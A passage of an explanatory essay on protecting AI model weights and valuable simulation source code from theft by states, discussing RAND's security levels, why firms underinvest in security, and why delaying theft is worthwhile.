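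This counts only the developer's own lead and leaves out the people a thief might harm with the model, who have no say in how much the developer spends. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore buy too little security. Google DeepMind similarly says its recommendations will work only if the whole field follows them, because a company that slows down alone bears the full burden while thieves turn to its competitors.

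### Stopping a determined state

Some security experts, including people RAND interviewed, think that no file in daily use is safe from a state determined to steal it. Chips must decrypt the weights to run the model, and people must build and maintain the machines. A state can threaten an employee's family, tamper with a shipment or wait several years for a mistake. States steal classified files from each other fairly regularly, even though those files are much better protected than anything at an AI company. RAND itself defines SL5 only as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

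I find no good way to keep a file secret forever from a top-priority state operation, but few files attract one. Most owners of valuable code or weights should worry more about standard state operations, which are far more common. Measures that stop those are worth having even if a top-priority operation would still succeed.

Delaying theft is also very useful for protecting weights. A stolen model loses most of its lead over free ones within two to ten months, so a developer that holds off a thief for a year protects most of the model's value to the thief. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme to go further and reach SL5, because the most capable future models may be valuable enough to justify a top-priority operation to steal them.

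Delaying theft helps much less with source code, because a good solver stays useful for decades. If some routines would be especially valuable to a weapons laboratory, their owner can leave them out of the commercial program and keep them on an isolated network, where only a few people can use them. Livermore does part of this by restricting who may use ParaDyn, its parallel version of DYNA3D.
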